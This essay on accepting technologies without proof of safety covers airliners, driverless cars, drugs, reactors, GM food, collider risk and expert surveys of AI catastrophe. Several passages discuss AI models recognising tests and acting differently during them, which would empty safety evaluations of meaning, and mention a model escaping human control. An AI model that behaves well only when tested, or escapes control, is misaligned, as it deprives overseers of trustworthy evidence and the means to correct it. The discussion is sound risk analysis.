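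These results are convincing because the improvement is so large and injuries are so much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people in the 271 million miles Waymo's cars had driven. Even if Waymo's cars had killed no one, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that the easiest of Kalra and Paddock's tests requires.

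Waymo's comparison has other weaknesses. It leaves out motorways and cities with heavy snow, and human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo has to adjust for missing ones. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical partly because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than ordinary crash data. In a separate study of roughly 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That 68% reduction is smaller than the one Waymo found, but it covers a different set of crashes and is still far too large to be due to chance.

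So the real test took place on public roads, where people other than the passengers took part without being asked. This was tolerable mainly because an early mistake could kill only a few people.

### Medicines

Medicine is the most encouraging precedent for AI because regulators routinely license drugs that their makers don't fully understand. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, for example, though nobody knows exactly how it steadies mood.

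A new drug is usually tested on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, and finally on a few thousand. In the large trials, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The two groups should then be alike in age, diet, genes and everything else, apart from chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. If one group does much better or worse, the drug is almost certainly the reason, even if nobody knows how it works in the body.

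Suppose a trial gives 3,000 people a drug and 3,000 a placebo, and 1% of those on the placebo have a heart attack within a year. If the drug doubles the risk, the trial should show about 60 heart attacks in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(60 + 30), or 9.5. A difference of 30 is more than three times that, so the researchers would very probably notice the harm.

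A rare side effect is much harder to find. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people taking it will be affected. If 10 million people later take it, about 1,000 of them will have liver failure. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and some drugs are withdrawn. Tens of millions of people took Merck's painkiller Vioxx after American regulators approved it in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004, when a trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

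Regulators also approve drugs that can cause harm, if the benefits outweigh the known risks for a particular group of patients. This is why doctors may give cancer patients drugs that would be too dangerous to use for headaches. AI models aren't limited to a particular group in this way, and the same chatbot is used by surgeons, lonely teenagers and people planning crimes.

Drug approval took its present form in response to the thalidomide disaster. Around 1960, thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere were born with severe malformations after their mothers took the sedative. In 1962 Congress made manufacturers show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works, in addition to the evidence of safety that the law already required.

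### Reactors

American regulators could not use randomised trials to measure the risk of a nuclear meltdown, and they licensed dozens of reactors before anyone had thoroughly estimated the chance of a serious accident. They relied on "defence in depth", which means putting several barriers between the fuel and the public, including a heavy containment building, and adding emergency systems for the accidents that engineers considered credible.

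In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate the probability of a core meltdown. It was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment on power reactors. The analysts started with a mishap such as a broken pipe and drew a tree of what might happen next, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. They used records of valves, pumps and switches to estimate how likely each system was to fail. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that sequence, and added up the chances of all the sequences that ended in a meltdown.

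For a simple example, suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Two emergency pumps each fail to start one time in 100, and either is enough to keep the core cool. If the pumps fail independently, the core melts this way once in 10 million years:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Now suppose a fire or a maintenance error disables both pumps at once one time in 1,000. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and meltdowns become eleven times as frequent. The estimate depends mostly on how often these shared failures happen, for which there may be hardly any data.

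Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. According to the study's summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

Critics had a recent example of a shared failure. In March 1975, a few months before the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be separate. Littlewood and Strigini later objected more broadly that conventional assessments count failures from worn-out parts but not from design mistakes, even though design mistakes appear to cause many accidents in complex systems.

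In its 1978 report to the commission, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method and said regulators should use it more. But the group found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and it could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also thought the summary was misleading. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

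Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. American power reactors had by then run for a combined total of roughly 500 years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, the chance of having one by then was about 2.5%.

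The Three Mile Island accident strengthened the case for probabilistic risk assessment. Regulators had focused on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger, and the accident involved both. Official inquiries urged regulators to use the method more, and in 1995 the commission adopted a policy of doing so throughout its work. The method was useful for finding a plant's weak points, but its estimate of overall risk never regained the same authority.

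The scepticism about that figure seems justified. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 years in total, so Rasmussen's estimate implies roughly one meltdown. There have been at least five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The comparison is imperfect because his team studied two American reactors, and others differ in design or site. But the three Fukushima reactors melted down because one tsunami cut off their power, which is the kind of shared failure that worried the critics.

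### Five conditions that made this possible

These histories suggest five conditions under which people can reasonably trust a technology without proof. The older technologies meet most of them:

| Condition | Airliners | Driverless cars | Medicines | Reactors | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are limited in size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not always |
| Trials are many and alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
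| The product stays fixed after approval | Mostly | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| An independent body can refuse it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| The product does not respond to being tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

People can learn from accidents only if the damage is limited. The thalidomide disaster ended when doctors stopped prescribing the drug, and lawmakers could then change the rules. Most AI failures do far less harm than thalidomide did. The exceptions would be a model that helped someone make a highly contagious virus, or one that escaped human control. A company also runs the same model in millions of places at once, so a single fault can appear in all of them on the same day.

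AI gets far more trials than any drug, since people hold many millions of conversations with chatbots every day. But the trials differ because users keep finding new things to ask, companies connect models to new software, and attackers search for ways to make the models fail. Serious reactor accidents were too rare to provide much data, so engineers estimated their likelihood by combining the failure rates of parts. This is hardly possible with a neural network, which has no parts like valves or pumps with failure records.

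A pill approved in 1990 has the same active ingredient today. When a manufacturer modifies an airliner, the FAA expects it at least to assess how the change affects the original safety assessment. Driverless cars are closer to AI because their software keeps changing. Waymo combines the crashes of many software versions because each version has driven too few miles to be judged separately, so its excellent record partly reflects programs it no longer uses. AI companies release new models every few months, and even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone gives it access to a bank account or a laboratory.

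An independent body matters because a company with a product to sell will tend to read ambiguous evidence favourably. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate, which spared most American families the birth defects it caused. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of the driverless-car company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. No American agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release. An agency that does approve products may also be less independent than it looks. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

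The remaining condition is that a product behaves the same way in tests as in use. A pill can't tell whether it is in a trial, but some products do respond to tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had caught the difference by measuring exhaust on the open road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, though it doesn't necessarily do so.

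### Is AI like the others?

Early aircraft and medicines met few of the conditions for being accepted without proof of safety, and people created the rest. This is a good argument that AI could come to be accepted in the same way. Governments could set up an agency with the power to refuse approval for a model, and could require companies to leave a model unchanged once it is approved. Doctors prescribe lithium although its mechanism is not fully explained, which shows that a model could be accepted without a full explanation of how it works. A model is in some ways easier to study than a patient, since researchers can copy it, repeat the same conversation a million times and change a single number inside it to see what happens.

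Engineers can also limit how much they rely on a system they can't verify. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had worked. Plants also needed separate protection. A company could likewise keep AI out of any job in which one failure in 10,000 would be catastrophic. This approach becomes harder to maintain as ambitions grow. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proposed British reactor required a protection system 100 times as reliable as one from 20 years earlier, although engineers' ability to demonstrate such reliability had not improved to match.

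The argument against the comparison is that two of the conditions may fail together for AI. Evidence about the older technologies came from tests before release and accidents afterwards. If an AI system can recognise a test, good results before release may mean little. If there is no limit to the damage it could do, evidence from accidents may come too late to use. Either problem might be manageable alone, but no technology that people have learned to trust had both. Volkswagen's cars produced misleading test results, but the harm was gradual and the cars could be recalled. A reactor can do enormous damage, but it doesn't behave differently when inspected.

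This second argument seems stronger, but only for some systems. A program that sorts post or reads X-rays can follow the same path as medicines and driverless cars, and there is no reason to wait for a proof. But companies sell general-purpose models, and a model that helps with homework may also be able to help someone make a virus. An agency that wanted to treat the two uses differently would have to rely on the company's safeguards to separate them.

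### What the absence of proof shows

People sometimes argue that AI must be dangerous because no one can prove it safe. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, shows why this is a weak argument. Call a technology dangerous if its risks are greater than society would accept. Then

odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if safe)

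The lack of a safety proof is only slight evidence that a technology is dangerous. A dangerous technology is certain to lack one, since nobody can correctly prove something false, but a safe technology is very likely to lack one too, as airliners and medicines do. If 98% of safe technologies have no such proof, its absence multiplies the odds of danger by 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. Someone who began with a 10% belief that AI is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9, should end with 10.2%.

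A test result can be much more informative than the absence of a proof. Suppose that 60% of dangerous models fail a certain safety test, compared with 5% of safe ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 12, raising the probability from 10% to 57%, while a pass lowers it to 4.5%. But suppose that dangerous models recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever they do. Only 6% of them now fail, so a failure raises the probability from 10% to just under 12%, and a pass lowers it to 9.9%. The test is then almost as uninformative as the missing proof.

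The same calculation leaves the chance of disaster at 10%, which would be intolerable in an airliner, so it doesn't support the claim that AI must be fine because aircraft lack proofs too. Deciding whether the starting figure should be 10%, a hundredth of that, or much more requires other evidence, such as how models behave, what they can do, and how well their developers understand and control them.

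The lack of a proof is stronger evidence of danger when proofs are easy to get. If half of all safe technologies had one, its absence would double the odds that a technology is unsafe, raising the probability from 10% to 18%. Proofs may soon be that common for ordinary software, because AI can now write in weeks the kind of proof that once took years. A company that sells an encryption library without a proof may then have to explain why. For a chatbot, the lack of a proof will remain very weak evidence of danger, because nobody can yet state its safety as a mathematical requirement.

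## When have the public and scientists disagreed about a technology's risk?

In 2014 the Pew Research Center put the same 13 questions about science to the American public and to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society* (2015) reports that the two groups were at least 10 percentage points apart on 11 of them. The public was warier than scientists of genetically modified (GM) food and nuclear power, and less worried about climate change:

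| View | Public | AAAS scientists |
|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 37% | 88% |
| The country should build more nuclear plants | 45% | 65% |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 50% | 87% |
| Climate change is a very serious problem | 33% | 77% |

The 33% comes from a 2013 survey that asked about "global warming". The nuclear question is also less about danger than the others, because a scientist may think reactors are safe and still oppose new ones because of their cost. Pew's staff looked for a pattern that would explain the gaps but found none, according to *Study reveals wide gaps in opinion between scientists and general public* (Santhanam, 2015).

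### Genetically modified food

The 51-point gap over GM food was the widest of the thirteen. The evidence since then has supported the scientists. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) cites a 2016 report by the US National Academies and a 2019 review by a Japanese panel, both of which found a good case that the foods are safe. Yet in the 20 places Pew surveyed, a median of 48% called GM foods unsafe and 13% called them safe.

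GM food arrived in Britain at a bad time. Tomato paste made from GM tomatoes went on sale in February 1996. A month later the government, which had insisted for years that British beef was safe, announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. In 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged his experiment too flawed to show this, but supermarkets were soon taking GM ingredients out of their products.

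People may not hold these opinions strongly. In Pew's 20-place survey, a median of 37% said they didn't know enough to judge. When a 2019 Eurobarometer survey showed Europeans a list of 15 worries about food, only 27% were concerned about GM ingredients, which came eighth. ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019) interprets this as a lack of concern. ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology, so it had reason to welcome the result, but GM ingredients were also missing from the top five worries in EFSA's *Food Safety in the EU* (2025), where pesticide residues led with 39%. Many people will tell a pollster that GM food is dangerous without giving it much priority, and the same is true of AI.

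### Nuclear power

American support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes*. Accidents explain the later changes less well. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and 62% did in 2010. Supporters still outnumbered opponents until 2015, despite the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011. A majority opposed nuclear energy only in 2016, when, as Gallup points out, gas prices were fairly low. By 2025 support was back at 61%, and Gallup suggests that inflation had helped.

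Support for building more nuclear plants recovered similarly in Pew's surveys, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with gains of about 15 points in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 40% of supporters gave clean or low-carbon power as their main reason, and only 13% gave safety. Among opponents, 44% cited safety concerns. Many Americans seem to have found new reasons to want reactors without changing their minds about the danger.

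Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 53% of Americans still opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001. A local AI data centre is even less popular, according to Gallup's *Energy* page.

The history of reactor risk assessment shows that the danger of a meltdown remains hard to estimate. So far, though, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear power has killed well under a hundredth as many people as coal for the same amount of electricity, mainly because of coal's air pollution. People who feared reactors and accepted coal plants misjudged which was more dangerous.

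### Climate change

Scientists warned about climate change, and much of the public doubted them. The share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming was 77% in 2006 and early 2007, about 60% in 2009 and 2010, and 72% in 2014. The scientific case kept growing stronger over those years. In 2021 the UN's climate panel called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 to find out what changed public concern about climate change. Statements by politicians and the state of the economy mattered most, extreme weather had no measurable effect, and efforts to inform people about the science had only a small one. Politics can also quickly change people's views of the remedies. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who would put renewable energy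 ahead of fossil fuels fell from 65% in 2020 to 28% in 2026, while the share of Democrats was still 83%.

### Ignorance or distrust?

Many scientists explain such gaps by saying that the public fears a technology because it doesn't understand it, and that better teaching would change people's minds. Critics call this the deficit model. After Pew's 2015 report, scientists partly blamed weak science education and their own poor outreach, according to the International Business Times. Critics often trace the model to a 1985 Royal Society report on public understanding of science, but Nerlich (2017) reread the report and found no contempt for the public in it.

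Data on GM food give the model some support. Among Dutch people with some education beyond school, half of those who had taken at least three science courses thought GM food safe, compared with 27% of those who had taken fewer. But people who choose science courses may already trust scientists more. The model does badly on climate change, where Pew Research Center's *The Politics of Climate* (2016) found that knowledge of science had only a limited connection with people's beliefs. General education also can't easily explain why 74% of American men but only 44% of women favour more nuclear plants, because American women are at least as likely as men to have a degree.

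The sociologist Brian Wynne offered a different explanation in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain had brought down radioactive caesium from Chernobyl in May 1986. Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, but when the three weeks ended the government extended it indefinitely. The last controls on British farms ended in 2012.

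The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The scientists also gave little weight to what the farmers knew. When researchers fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that binds caesium, farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would lose condition. The researchers went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

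The farmers also lived beside the Sellafield nuclear complex. A reactor fire there in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had kept the details secret. Some farmers therefore wondered whether all the caesium had come from Chernobyl. Wynne argues that people in this position are judging whether the institutions in charge deserve to be believed, and that they judge sensibly, from experience.

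This explains the Cumbrian case very well, and it fits Pew's finding that 67% of Americans said scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops, which is a judgement about scientists rather than the crops. But people can have good reasons for distrust and still be wrong about the risk. A shopper who remembers the assurances about beef may reasonably doubt an assurance about GM tomato paste, even though the paste is safe to eat.

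Distrust of scientists can also raise or lower public fear, depending on what the scientists say. It makes people more afraid of GM food, which scientists say is safe, and less afraid of climate change, which scientists say is dangerous. The deficit model does not easily explain this, because it is hard to see why ignorance would cause too much fear in one case and too little in the other.

### A pause before any evidence of harm

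Scientists, like the public, have sometimes had to judge a danger they couldn't measure. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put the result into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to work with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

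In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the moratorium covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it.

The following February, 155 people, including 21 from the news media, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They had little data, and they agreed to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the risk rather than try to settle how dangerous the work was. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the overwhelming majority supported letting most of the research proceed under conditions that minimized the risk.

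The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological protection. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments had taken place without any documented hazard to public health.

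Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that the fears behind the pause now appear "greatly overstated", but they still call the episode a success. That seems right, because in 1974 nobody knew that the experiments were safe, the delay was short, and an escaped cancer-causing microbe might have been impossible to recall. Caution did have a downside, though. At a 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow the fight against cancer, and that scientists who believed in that fight should accept some risk.

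The biologists' motives were mixed, too. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field. They also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg defends the omission by saying that those problems were still far off, while the experiments were about to begin.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

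In 1999, the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that, in the worst case, would convert everything it touched until the whole Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek thought this was not plausible. Newspapers took up the story anyway, and Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

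Their best evidence was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from elsewhere in the galaxy, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The physicist Arnon Dar and two colleagues used a related argument about exploding stars to calculate that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. They concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years.

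Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that this doesn't follow. A limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion per year, and

500 million years × 2 per billion years = 1

If the true risk were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth within the 500 million years would be about 63%. Kent also multiplied the ten-year limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. The first version of the Brookhaven report had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A later version omitted the phrase after Kent objected, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked the government for a new authorisation.

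Other errors took longer to find. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's survival proves little about the risk of catastrophe, because only people on a surviving planet can observe its survival. They calculated a new limit on the risk, meant to avoid this problem. Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the new calculation also contained a fundamental error.

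The same questions came up over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the European laboratory CERN. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written for CERN, estimated that cosmic rays had already repeated the LHC's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly through the planet, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. The review argued that very dense stars would stop even the fast ones, and those stars have survived. It found "no conceivable danger". Michelangelo Mangano, one of its authors, spoke elsewhere of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

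How much comfort should anyone take from a number like that? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it gives the chance of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is correct. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement "the safety argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The public needs P(X), the overall chance of catastrophe, which also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely a catastrophe would be if it is.

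Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we allow only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and if it is, only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that its argument is flawed. If that figure had been 1 in 10⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the result would have dropped only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million. A lower figure makes almost no difference unless the argument behind it is also more reliable.

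A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Dar's argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Physicists have made such errors when lives were at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

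One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported. That is true of a moderate estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also recommend using several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail together. The safety case for the LHC used this approach. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago. If they were neutral, the dense stars would have shown the damage.

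The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument. But an error in a paper about strangelets doesn't cause strangelets to form. Even if the Brookhaven report had been full of errors, a particle that could destroy the planet would still have been very unlikely, so a figure far below 0.15% seems defensible. The formula shows that the number in a safety report is not the risk, but it can't be used to calculate the risk without an estimate of P(X|not A).

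The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 and has done no harm, as almost every physicist expected. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What carries over to AI

Scientists largely agreed about GM food and climate change, and later evidence supported them, so it is possible to say who was right in those older disputes. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger of AI, so there is no expert consensus to compare public opinion with. Distrust also has less predictable effects when experts disagree. Someone who distrusts AI companies may think they are hiding the danger or exaggerating it to make their products sound powerful.

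The flawed-argument formula matters less for overall estimates of AI risk than it did for colliders. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny, and doubts about a moderate estimate can lower it as easily as raise it. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 5%, but we think there is an even chance that the expert's reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. Our combined estimate is then 3%, which is lower than the expert's figure but still far too high to ignore.

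The chance that a safety argument is wrong matters much more for an AI company's safety case than it did for the LHC. Suppose a company concludes that its model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the safety case is mistaken, perhaps because the model recognised the tests, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if so, the risk is about 1 in 5,000. Independent arguments would help, as they did for the LHC, but the physicists' best argument was that particles have been colliding in nature for billions of years, and there is no such natural record for large language models.

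Kent's advice applies to AI almost unchanged. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the result to be included. CERN commissioned its own review, and four of the five authors worked there. AI companies also do much of their own safety testing, and they have far more money at stake.

Asilomar shows that researchers can stop before anyone has been hurt and start again under rules that loosen with experience. It would be difficult to copy for AI, because the NIH paid for most of the American research and could withhold the money, whereas AI companies raise their own. Berg doubted that the model would work for disputes full of "economic self-interest", and thought it had succeeded partly because scientists acted before an entrenched opposition had formed. When prominent AI researchers and executives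 called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company stopped.

The recovery of public support for nuclear power suggests that fear of AI could also fade for reasons unrelated to safety. Americans warmed to reactors when they wanted cheaper and cleaner electricity. They may well warm to AI too if it starts to cure diseases or lower their bills.

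## What do AI experts believe about the danger, and how does the public differ?

AI experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but they also think a large AI accident is more likely. They disagree far more about human extinction, with typical estimates of its probability ranging from about 0.1% in one group to 25% in another. Much of that range comes from differences in whom researchers ask and how they describe the disaster.

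### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best current evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to collect precise forecasts that people can later check. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been unusually active in earlier research, so they may not think quite like other Americans, although the institute weights their answers to match the population.

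In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these odds by 62% gives rough overall chances of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

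The threshold is low, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. The panel also considered a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' medians depend on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

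In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The institute's summary shows that the public expects fewer large accidents than experts do, but it gives no figure for the public on catastrophes.

How likely is rapid progress? In LEAP's first waves, in 2025, experts put it at about 23% on average. Applying the 10% risk to that share and the 2% risk to everything else gives

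(0.23 × 10%) + (0.77 × 2%) ≈ 3.8%

The combined risk should be somewhat higher, because the panel also considered a moderate scenario, whose risk presumably lies between those of the other two. The sum is only a rough guide, because the 23% comes from a question about how many panellists would later describe progress as rapid, which is not quite the same as the probability of rapid progress.

Experts also disagreed about whether an AI disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected that smaller accidents would first frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

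### A million deaths, or $100 billion

Another panel gave much higher odds of catastrophe. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts from companies, universities, governments and safety institutes. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. For five of the risks, they put the chance above 10% even with practical, cost-effective precautions.

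Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the largest of these risks as a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities to make weapons or do enough harm to kill millions of people. But the study defined catastrophe more broadly, to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a vast intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy, so an expert could predict one without expecting anyone to die.

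Even so, the two panels are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks clearly overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings. But even if they overlapped completely, the combined risk would be at least as high as the largest single risk, about 20%. LEAP's experts implied only about 16% by 2031, for an event that might kill as few as 50 people.

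The intangible harms may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the Delphi experts judged 24 risks one at a time, and people tend to give every item on a list a noticeable probability. The study also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. LEAP asked about the total directly, so its figure seems the better estimate.

### The 5% figure

The best-known estimate, which predates both panels, comes from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. One version of a question, given to 1,321 of them, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

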